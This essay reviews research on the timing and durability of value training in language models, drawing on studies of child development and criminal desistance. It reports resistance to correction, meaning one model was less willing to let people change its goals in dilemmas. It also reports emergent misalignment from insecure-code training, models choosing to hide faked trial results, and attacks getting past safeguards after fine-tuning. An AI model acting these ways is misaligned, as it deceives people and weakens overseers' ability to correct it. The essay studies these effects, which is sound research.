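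The English and Romanian Adoptees study compared 165 children adopted from Romania by British families with 52 adoptees born in Britain, following both groups into young adulthood. Most of the Romanian children had lived in institutions, for up to 43 months. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems in young adulthood as the British-born group. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to be inattentive, to have autistic traits and to be overfamiliar with strangers, even after about twenty years in ordinary homes. But their IQs had largely caught up, and about a fifth of them had no problems at any assessment.

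Here too, the effects of age and amount of exposure are almost impossible to separate. Most of the children had entered an institution in their first weeks, so a child who left at 24 months had usually spent about 24 months there. The second half of the first year may be a sensitive period, or six months of severe neglect may be more than most babies can take at any age. To find out, researchers would need to compare children who had entered at different ages and stayed equally long.

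### Young voters

Political attitudes are values, and the evidence on them doesn't favor the earliest years. In 1989 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin analyzed surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times over a few years. Attitudes changed most among people aged 18 to 25. After that they were fairly stable, and they didn't grow steadily firmer with age, as they should if accumulated experience were the only cause.

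Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2023) modelled a voter's preferences as a weighted sum of the political events of their lifetime, using presidents' approval ratings to measure the events. The weights peaked at about 18, when an event counted roughly three times as much as at 40. Events in early childhood counted for little. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014) found that Americans who had lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to believe that success depends on luck and to want the government to redistribute income.

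These are correlations, and a generation that lived through a recession also has many other experiences in common. The pattern may also have little to do with biology, since many people leave home, start work and first vote at around 18. If there is an impressionable period for political values, it comes after many years of learning from parents. The equivalent period in a model would come well after the first tokens of pretraining.

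### Networks without a biological clock

A neural network's capacity to change doesn't decline with age unless its developers design it to, so researchers can use networks to test whether the lasting effects of early experience depend on biology. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) begins with the example of cataracts. If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the eye may never see normally, because the brain has already adapted to a blurred image.

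To imitate this, Achille and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs, first on blurred versions and then for 160 passes on sharp ones. When the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases its final error rate was three times the normal one. They also blurred the photographs for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The same amount of blur did the most harm when it began about 30 passes in, and little or none when it began much later.

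A falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when the rate stayed constant. Achille and colleagues looked instead at how sensitive the network's output was to each of its weights. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by roughly

F × δ²

where F is a quantity called the Fisher information. The total F rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to blur while F was high. They conclude that the network builds its strong connections early and then struggles to reorganize them. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that the lasting damage is greater in deeper networks.

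Not every early deficit had a lasting effect. When Achille and colleagues turned the photographs upside down instead of blurring them, the network recovered completely once it was shown them the right way up. An upside-down photograph still has all its edges and textures, whereas blur removes the fine detail that everything else depends on. Replacing the images with random noise also did less harm than blur, because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blurred images to do without fine detail.

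*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is about children adopted abroad who forget their first language. Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands don't remember any Korean. They relearn its sound contrasts faster than other people learn them, but have no such advantage with its grammar.

Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognition models on German, then switched them abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, the models' accuracy in German fell to 25.9%, about what they scored when the audio was scrambled. Their final accuracy in French was 93.6%, against 93.7% for models that had learned only French. The earlier German training still helped when the researchers taught them German again. They needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach a set standard than the French-only models did. They were also faster than models that had started with English, so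 the advantage came mostly from having learned German in particular.

The learning rate never declined, so no critical period had closed. The amount of training in the first language doesn't explain the traces well either. On average across several pairs of languages, they were strongest after a moderate amount of that training and slightly weaker after more. They were concentrated in the network's lowest layers, which process raw sound, and swapping those layers with the ones from a model trained only on French removed much of the advantage. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features resist change because so much else is built on them, and they expect higher-level knowledge such as grammar to leave weaker traces.

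In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) got a different result with another kind of speech model. They trained models on recordings of parents talking to small children, in one language and then another. People usually find a second language harder the later they start it, but these models did as well or better in their second language when they started it later. They also lost more of their first language when they had trained on it for longer, the opposite of what happens in people. Koga and colleagues note that ordinary text models don't show the human pattern either, unless researchers deliberately make them less able to change.

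These results are compatible because Koga and colleagues tested how well models could tell sounds apart at the end of training, not how fast they relearned a lost language. Even in their experiment, every model that started with another language did worse than one that had learned only the test language. The order of training can therefore affect a network even if it has nothing like a child's window for learning languages.

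Order also affects language models trained on text. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) gave models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters either English or other data, such as code or Finnish, for the first half of training, and mostly English for the second. The models that started with other data were worse at predicting English at the end. They had also seen much less English, so this result doesn't separate the effect of order from that of quantity. Harwani and Zheng reduced the harm by replacing 30% of the updates with English throughout training. For reasoning skills, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that abstract training data helped most before a model learned language, helped less in the middle, and, when given afterwards, produced no average gain on question-answering.

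None of these studies concerns values. Early values should be hard to dislodge if they resemble the fine detail in a photograph, but later training should overwrite them fairly easily if they are more like grammar or a picture's orientation. A value such as honesty seems closer to the latter, since a model needs to learn a good deal of language before it can represent lying. I am wary of settling the question by analogy, though, and several groups have now tested it directly.

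### Late stories and delayed safety lessons

Tice and colleagues, whose stories about well-behaved AI systems led models to choose fewer misaligned actions, also varied when the stories appeared. They spread the stories throughout training for one model, and for others added them only in midtraining or in an extra stage that made up about the last 1% of training. Before post-training, the late stories changed the models' choices more than the spread-out ones did, as the simple rule with a constant learning rate predicts.

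After post-training, the order narrowly reversed. The model trained on stories throughout chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of dilemmas, and the model trained on them only in the last stage did so in 15.2%. With only one run per version, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The late model was also trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. This result is attractive for developers because adding stories to a finished base model costs far less than training a new one.

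In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, they began to add examples of refusals and harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger. In one set of models, they also tagged harmful passages. They trained one more model on safe text throughout.

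No starting time was best in every test. When the models generated text normally, those that started the lessons at 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training, and the model that had no lessons was the least safe. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, and the model that had started at 20% held up best. But starting at 0% was best when the models generated text with a method that drops any continuation likely to lead to the marker. Models that started earlier also had more distinct internal representations of safe and harmful text.

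Models that started safety lessons earlier also had more of them, which complicates the comparison. Sam and colleagues point out that more lessons didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't explain all the differences. The start time also determined when a model first encountered harmful subjects. A delayed start might therefore give good results because the model learned about ordinary life first, rather than because safety lessons work better late.

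An experiment with toy networks suggests why starting with mostly one kind of material might help. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, taught small networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples that came with it. When one task made up 90% of the training at first and the mix gradually became even, all 100 networks learned both tasks. When the mix was even throughout, only 22 of 100 did. The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one task. Those that had learned both tasks together often refused the other one too, because they used the same internal pathway for both.

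In the copying tasks, it made no difference which one came first, so the benefit came from separating them. Bruijns and colleagues then tried a made-up language with its own grammar. Networks trained early on mostly grammatical sentences followed the rules more reliably after fine-tuning. These were only grammar rules, but the result suggests that an early period of good examples could help a model keep good and bad conduct apart.

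### Reflections from the start

The strongest evidence for starting early comes from Minder and colleagues, who wanted to expose a model to its intended character from the first token of training. They took 500 billion tokens of text, mostly from the web, and picked out every document that a classifier had marked as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. These 51 million documents made up about 10% of the total. Another model then wrote a short comment on each one, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power.

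The comments, which Minder and colleagues call reflections, are in the first person and average 53 tokens. Each appears after a special marker at a random point in its document and responds only to the text before it. The same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. So the model learns to predict the document as usual, and also what one character would think of it.

They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and one at both times. The other two had no reflections, and one of these also wasn't trained to predict the harmful documents. The early and late versions were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, so the early one did not get more training. All five then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the character's voice.

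Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report or hide them. The early version chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late version, which did no better than the model without reflections. The early version also did better on questions about the constitution, by 14 points on the hardest ones.

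It also differed in its choices in the dilemmas, which favored truthfulness and justice most, while those of the late version and the two without reflections put learning and creativity first. Truthfulness is prominent in the constitution, which doesn't mention creativity.

All the versions with reflections resisted attempts to trick them into helping with something harmful better than the versions without them, but here the late version did at least as well as the early one. Refusals were also more fragile than the early version's lead on the dilemmas. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's internal activity that produces refusals, every version began to comply, but the early version kept its lead.

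Starting early helped much less in a smaller experiment. When the models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, the early version beat the late one by only about 4 points on the dilemmas, and its lead on the hardest constitution questions was about half as large as in the bigger models. Minder and colleagues find it encouraging that the advantage grew with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend or show whether the results would hold for the largest models.

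### A trace that post-training brings out

At the end of pretraining, the early version differed little from the model with no reflections. In the dilemmas, it chose the risky option 2.8 points less often, and it answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the other model. After identical post-training, the gap on the dilemmas was 18.2 points, and the constitution scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The researchers had to word the questions differently before and after post-training, so the scores can't be compared across the two stages, but the gaps between the models are still informative.

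This happened only when post-training matched the character. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on the same requests with their original answers, which aren't in the character's voice, the early version gained no special advantage on the dilemmas. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character the model already knows. It also resembles the case of the forgotten German language, which ordinary tests didn't detect and which appeared only when the researchers taught it again.

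A further test supports this reading. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and did this separately for five articles. The early version still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never cited it. The early version must have learned about those articles in pretraining and carried that over to its answers as an assistant.

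Some of the effect remained after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the versions did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but those trained on reflections from the start stayed ahead. Starting early did not clearly help the models keep refusing harmful requests. On one set of directly harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version.

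The one worrying exception was in dilemmas about whether an AI should let people change its behaviour or goals, where the model with no reflections made the fewest risky choices. Instilling values early might therefore make a model more attached to those values and less willing to accept correction. However, this is only one of seven categories, and choosing between two described actions is very different from actually resisting correction.

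The experiment has other weaknesses. Minder and colleagues trained each version once and didn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Two AI reviewers judged only 43% of the dilemmas' risk labels correct, and the researchers used only those. However, the models ranked in the same order on the full set, and a 19-point gap is large enough to take seriously.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
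|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Documents about AI systems | Rewritten harmful text, refusals and warning markers | First-person reflections |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 80 | About 350 | About 170 |
| Amount of material | Late model got a tenth | Late starters got less | Same for both |
| Post-training | Ordinary | Ordinary | In the character's voice |
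| Test | Dilemmas | Harmful requests | Both |
| Best timing | Little difference | Depends on the use | Early for dilemmas, late is enough for harmful requests |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a value. Sam and colleagues measured whether models comply with harmful requests, and on such requests Minder and colleagues didn't find an advantage for starting early either. Refusing is closer to a habit maintained by recent practice than to a value. The remaining conflict is over the dilemmas, where Tice and colleagues found that late material worked almost as well as early material, while Minder and colleagues found that it hardly worked at all.

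The two results conflict more sharply once the amount of material is considered. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the late model nearly matched the early one with a tenth as much synthetic text, so with an equal amount it might have caught up or pulled ahead. In the other experiment, the late version had the same amount of material as the early one and still fell far behind.

The similarity between the tests and the training text probably matters more. Tice and colleagues wrote their stories around the same dilemmas that produced the figures of 13.2% and 15.2%. A short run of such stories late in training may be enough to teach a model what to do in those dilemmas without changing what it does in other situations. In OpenAI's larger experiment, the same stories had no consistent effect on realistic tasks, which supports this explanation. But similarity can't be the only factor, because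 Minder and colleagues based their late reflections on a constitution, and those reflections barely helped even with questions about it.

The form of the material could also make a difference. A story describes what some AI did, while a reflection is an example of the assistant's own voice. Third-person reflections did little to improve the small models' adherence to the constitution, which suggests the voice matters. But Minder and colleagues tried them only from the start of training, so we don't know whether stories and reflections work best at different times.

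Model size alone explains little, because the largest model in the table showed almost no advantage for starting early. The number of tokens per parameter explains slightly more. Harwani and Zheng found that early data did less harm to later learning in image networks with spare capacity, and a model that trains on more text per parameter has less spare capacity. In the two experiments by Minder and colleagues, the advantage for starting early was 4 points at about 60 tokens per parameter and 19 points at about 170. Tice and colleagues found an advantage of 2 points at about 80, so the only large advantage came from the model with the most text per parameter. But these are only three results, and they come from different methods.

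The learning rate may also explain the difference in results. Minder and colleagues introduced their late reflections while the rate was falling to zero, whereas Tice and colleagues raised it again for midtraining. A late example has less influence when the rate is near zero because the model barely changes in response. The late reflections still improved refusals, though, so the model was learning something from them.

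I find the difference in post-training the most convincing explanation. On the dilemmas, Minder and colleagues saw a benefit from starting early only when post-training used the character's voice. Tice and colleagues used ordinary post-training, which might have hidden a similar benefit in their models. If so, both results are right, and early material mainly gives a model something that suitable post-training can later develop. That would be an order effect, because the benefit would depend on what the model learns afterwards rather than on a critical period.

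### The missing comparison

None of these experiments included a model trained on the good examples only at the beginning. Tice and colleagues' "throughout" model was also trained on stories during midtraining, and Minder and colleagues' early version was trained on reflections until the end of pretraining. Both experiments compared spread-out examples with late ones. Any advantage from spreading them out could come from the early examples, the greater variety of text around them, or regular exposure to them.

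A decisive experiment would compare models that see the same examples in the first tenth of pretraining, in the last tenth, or evenly throughout. The amount of examples and the learning rate when they appear would be the same in every case. The experiment would test both stories and reflections, and give every model both ordinary post-training and post-training in the character's voice. That needs six pretraining runs, or 18 if each is done three times to measure chance variation. Minder and colleagues needed about 6,300 GPU-hours for each of their larger models, so 18 runs would take about 113,000. At the hourly price implied by Tice and colleagues' costs, that is roughly $200,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

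If only quantity matters, the three schedules should give similar results. If recent examples matter most, examples in the last tenth of training should have the strongest effect. If early examples have a lasting effect, those in the first tenth should have a stronger effect than those in the last, though perhaps only after the models receive the same post-training. The tests should include dilemmas unlike any in the training text and tasks in which the model has to act. It would also be useful to train the value out of each model and count how many examples it takes to bring it back, because testing conduct alone could miss a remaining trace of the value, as it would have missed the German.

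## Can later training undo what was absorbed?

A developer who starts from a finished base model can't change the text it was first trained on, and can only train it further and hope the new behavior lasts. Criminologists have studied a similar problem by following adult men with long criminal records to see who stopped offending and why.

### Marriage, work and therapy

Around 1940, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck began to study 500 boys from reform schools in Massachusetts. Decades later, the criminologists Robert Sampson and John Laub took over the records and traced some of the men to age 70. In their theory, social ties restrain people at every age, so a marriage, a steady job or military service can turn even a persistent offender away from crime. For example, he can't stay out all night or miss work without his wife or employer noticing.

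Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006), in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?*, compared men's married years with their unmarried ones, using 475 of the men up to age 32 and 52 of them up to age 70. A man who is already calming down is more likely to marry, so they weighted each year by one divided by the probability of his marital status that year, given his history. A married year counted five times if the man had a 20% chance of being married that year, and 1.25 times if he had an 80% chance. After this adjustment, the odds of committing a crime were about 35% lower in married years.

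The weights can only correct for what the records show. In *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, Bjerk objects that some other change in a man's life may lead him both to give up crime and to marry. Data on young Americans suggest that this bias can be large, and that weighting may even make it worse. *Family Formation and Crime* supports the objection, because it finds that arrests fall gradually by half, with marriage coming at the end of the decline. Pregnancy looks more like a turning point. Mothers' arrests fall steeply in its first months, and men's crime falls by 20% and stays down, although their arrests for domestic violence jump at the birth. *Does marriage reduce crime?*, a systematic review, covers 58 studies. Most of them link marriage to less crime, especially when the couple are close, but none shows that marriage is the cause.

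Programmes that try to resocialize offenders have a mixed record, and researchers suspected some group programmes for teenagers of doing harm. The best long-term evidence in their favour comes from Liberia. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 999 high-risk men to eight weeks of therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Ten years later, antisocial behavior such as robbery and drug selling was 0.2 standard deviations lower after therapy alone and 0.25 lower after therapy with cash. An earlier version, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, reports that men in both therapy groups were about half as likely as untreated men to do such things.

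The grant raised earnings for only a few months. Blattman and colleagues suggest that those months of honest business let the men practise what they had learned in therapy. The programme did not move anyone to a new neighbourhood, so its results are evidence against the idea that people always return to old habits unless their surroundings change permanently. But they don't show that surroundings are unimportant, since some of the men may have found new work or new friends because of the therapy.

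A person can relapse after meeting old friends again, but a model's weights stay the same between training runs, so it can relapse only if it is retrained. The surroundings that matter for a model are therefore the data in its next training run. If late change depends on lasting new surroundings, a correction should hold as long as later data supports it. If old habits return without that support, even harmless training on another subject should bring back some of the earlier behavior.

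### The pull of the larger corpus

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, so they may return to what they absorbed in pretraining even after alignment training, meaning post-training for good conduct. A pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of answers, which they call resistance. After alignment training, a model returns quickly toward that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction. They call this rebound, and expect it to be faster in models with more alignment training.

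Their argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in little space, because a token with probability p takes up

−log₂ p

bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. One extra bit per token costs far more in total on the pretraining text than on the alignment examples, because there is so much more pretraining text. So the best overall compression favors the larger dataset.

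Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Ji and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that when a small third dataset disturbs the model,

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

apart from a constant factor. Suppose there are 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 6 billion tokens of alignment examples, so that k is 1,000. If further training makes the pretraining text take up 0.001 more bits per token, the alignment examples take up about 1 more bit per token. Each token of a well-behaved answer is then half as probable as before, and a ten-token refusal is about a thousand times less likely. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff one less, and a large dataset corresponds to a stiff spring.

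The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all the data at once, but in practice alignment training comes last, which gives it an advantage. If the data were really pooled, alignment would have almost no effect from the start. For example, if a request is refused 10% of the time in the pretraining text and always in the alignment examples, a model trained on a thousand parts of the first to one part of the second would refuse it 10.1% of the time. Real post-training does far better. The formula is therefore better at explaining why alignment is the more fragile part than at predicting how quickly it will fail.

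To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained the earlier versions on answers from the later ones (forward) and the later versions on answers from the earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For one model the losses were 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward, but in several other cases they were nearly equal. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so backward training may have had a lower loss because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

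In a more direct test of rebound, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but got worse faster, and they ended up below the models trained on fewer. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

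### What remains after a rebound

A pull toward the original model should also help a model that has picked up something bad. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found this effect in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained some small base models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others on misaligned answers and then harmless ones. Both groups soon returned to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted.

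Their theory also explains why some lessons are easier to undo. Let a be the probability that the model gives a good answer, p⁺ the probability of each possible next token if the answer will be good, and p⁻ the same if it will be bad. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound is

−a Σ(p⁺)² + (1 − a) Σ(p⁻)²

and a negative value pulls the model away from good answers. Suppose a is 0.9 and bad answers are spread evenly over ten opening words. If every good answer opens with the same word, the rebound is −0.89. If good answers are also spread over ten openings, it is only −0.08. A single stock refusal should therefore be much easier to undo than a varied set.

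The experimental results were consistent with this. Models trained on refusals that followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than equally safe models trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instruction data. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces themselves in models of this size, so the experiments support the theory's general predictions but not its exact form.

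They also found a trace that elasticity doesn't explain. After the second stage, they picked versions of each model that scored about the same as the original, then repeated the first lesson. The longer a model had spent on that lesson the first time, the faster it learned it again. The adoptees who relearned Korean sounds quickly are a close human parallel. Misaligned models that harmless training had apparently corrected also became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training.

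### Replacing a stance

Opinions seem easier to change than the spring comparison suggests. Bhatia and colleagues also tracked how soon each stance approached its highest or lowest point during post-training. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they trained on WildChat, the 38-point rise in neutral answers about immigration was essentially complete after 9% of the fine-tuning.

The other Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also moved toward the balance of opinion in their training data. About 72% of the WildChat answers on these topics were neutral, while 67% of the answers in the synthetic Alpaca set were supportive. The real conversations in WildChat made the models more cautious, probably because the chatbot in them had been cautious. The researchers did not then train the models on something unrelated, so nobody knows how well the new stances would have survived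 it.

Standard preference data changed these stances much less, but the changes weren't always small. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and by 27 points with SimPO, which doesn't.

When the two answers in each preference pair took opposite sides, the result depended on the training method and the model's initial stance. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, but moved the model only part of the way when they opposed immigration. In theory, this kind of training multiplies the odds of a stance, which would produce that difference. If the odds are multiplied by five, a stance at 60% rises to 88%, while one at 5% reaches only 21%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed support by no more than two points in either direction, apparently because it penalizes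 distance from the starting model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested whether later training can remove absorbed values. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and wrote 25 versions of each question. They trained models on mixtures that ranged from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data, though less so when they reasoned before answering.

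Eleven versions of one Llama model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, received further training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored an even balance in every version when between 40% and 60% of the new examples came from each side. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on balanced data changed the versions little, and offsetting a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing examples. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, no mixture of examples restored balance in some versions. GRPO relies on differences in reward between the model's own answers, so it may provide little training signal when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

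Two models with the same opinions can also differ in how firmly they hold them. Liu and colleagues tried to push the models toward the other party, either by scaling back the last change to their weights or by fine-tuning them on that party's answers. These are the shares of answers that switched in models with two stages of training:

| Preference after the first and last stages | Scaling back the last change | Fine-tuning on opposing answers |
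|---|---|---|
| Republican, then Republican | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, then Democratic | 1% | 26% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 48% | 35% |

Scaling back a reversal predictably undoes much of it, so the last column, where every model got new training against its current view, is better evidence of fragility. Arguments in the prompt would not have revealed the difference, since no more than 2% of answers switched in any of these four groups when the prompt said that a source endorsed the other side's answer. A developer who tests a corrected model only by arguing with it could therefore overestimate how secure the correction is. These figures come from one model and one kind of opinion, though.

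A removed preference could also return through another model. Liu and colleagues had opinionated Llama models answer general knowledge, common-sense and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the opinions, even when the smaller models were from the Qwen and OLMo families. Cloud and colleagues had found that number sequences passed on traits only between models with the same or very similar bases, so full answers to ordinary questions may carry more information than numbers do about the model that wrote them.

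### Repairing emergent misalignment

The quickest repairs on record are of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that, after GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, training on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to zero. This suggests that the insecure code had not rewritten the model's character from scratch, because reversing such a change should have taken more than a fiftieth as many examples.

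Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the model with correct health advice. After about the same number of examples, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. But at the end of the longer training, it was more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behavior, while training on the same subject does more to reverse its source. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some remained above their original level after 180 steps.

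A model's good character seems to survive bad training, even when its behavior gets worse. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes internal features that became less active when models turned bad. Turning some of them back up made the models behave well again. Recovery may also depend on restoring a skill that the bad training damaged. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models that practiced recognizing their own writing recovered from all three kinds of bad training, each of which had weakened that skill. Practicing another skill helped only in the two cases where that skill had declined.

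Other studies found slower or less complete recoveries. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), a full-size model recovered almost completely after bad training on trivia, but smaller models still gave more harmful answers than before, and their descriptions of themselves improved more than their behavior did.

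Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations to see whether these would fully repair it. The model then passed the usual tests. When the prompt told it to format its answer like code, only about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, though this was ten times the rate without that instruction. When they instead mixed the insecure code with good conversations from the beginning, with the code making up 20% of the data, 22% of answers to the same kind of prompt were misaligned. Correcting the model afterwards seems to have worked much better than diluting the bad examples, though the experiment wasn't designed to compare the two.

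Preventing emergent misalignment may be even easier than repairing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of their task performance. Emergent misalignment may be an unusually easy case for repair because it is a brief, late addition to a model with a well-practised good character. What a model absorbs throughout pretraining could be far harder to undo.

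### After the correction

Developers and their customers often train a corrected model further, for example to answer questions about a company's products. To measure how much of the correction survives, researchers need to give an uncorrected model the same training and compare the two. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers first trained models to follow cues in the prompt less often, then gave them 125 steps of harmless training. The Gemma models seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same training also made the original model follow cues more often. After the researchers subtracted that increase, none of the losses in Gemma was clearly different from zero. An apparent return to old behavior can therefore be a new effect of the latest training.

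Fine-tuning on ordinary data can nonetheless make a model much less safe. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. When they picked the examples at random, the share of attacks that got past one model's safeguards rose from 2% to 13%. They then picked examples by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each example would change the model's weights. Examples with the largest gradients raised the share to 18%, while those with mid-sized gradients raised it only to 6%.

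Bach and colleagues also changed the models' weights at random to test how robust their safety was. The models kept 83% to 88% of their original safety after training on examples with mid-sized gradients, compared with 62% to 72% after training on those with the largest gradients. The most damaging examples tended to be questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' wordier style. Training on them also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts, though the differences were modest. The examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but models trained on them learned their new tasks slightly less well.

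Selecting examples this way slows the loss of a correction but doesn't renew it. Huang and colleagues' results on relearning suggest that renewal could take little training, so a developer could mix some varied good examples into every later training run. This is the safest choice on present evidence, although none of these studies compares it with a single thorough correction. Suppressing a behavior leaves it easy to bring back, as happened with the code-like prompts. Replacing the behavior by training on good examples from the same situations works better, but the opinions that Liu and colleagues reversed were still easier to overturn than opinions that had never changed.

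Renewal also requires someone to keep doing it. A spouse or employer who keeps a man out of trouble sees him most days. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over the model after release, because anyone can download the weights and train them on whatever they like.

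## Where does the comparison with children break down?

A man who gives up crime for his wife's sake cares what she thinks of him, but training does not depend on the model caring about anyone. Some critics think differences like this make the idea of raising a model a mistake. Others want to take the idea much further than developers do now.

### The case for raising a machine

Turing (1950) suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly to save labor. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind, even if they threw none of their work away. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages.

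Turing knew that a machine's education would have to differ from a child's, because the machine would have no legs and other children would make fun of it at school. He thought this mattered little, because Helen Keller had shown that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing if she and her teacher can communicate. His definitions of punishment and reward don't require the machine to feel anything. Punishment is a signal that makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and reward is one that makes it more likely.

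Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. A pupil who learns only from them can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so Turing wanted most of the teaching to go through language. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings carry at most a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words stored as plain text, while Olmo 3 trained on trillions of tokens.

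Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, revive the idea for language models. They argue that developers teach skills first and values afterwards only because early models were too weak for their values to matter. They compare adding values this late to putting lipstick on a pig, because users can still trick the finished models into misbehaving.

They propose five changes to pretraining. A single "I" would narrate all the text, so a novel would begin with the narrator sitting down to read it. The narrator would learn facts through experiences, such as a forestry lesson from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The narrator would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative, whereas a model now only observes strangers talking. The material would progress from simple to complex, defining honesty long before it introduced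 ethical dilemmas in journalism. The text would express the chosen values from the first token.

Aydin and colleagues hope that knowledge and values would then be too entangled for anyone to remove the values without losing the knowledge. They warn against relying too much on human intuitions, but add that people are the only generally intelligent organisms we know of that anyone has aligned. This is a good reason to look at childhood first, but a weaker reason to expect the same methods to work on AI models, because they don't start out as human babies.

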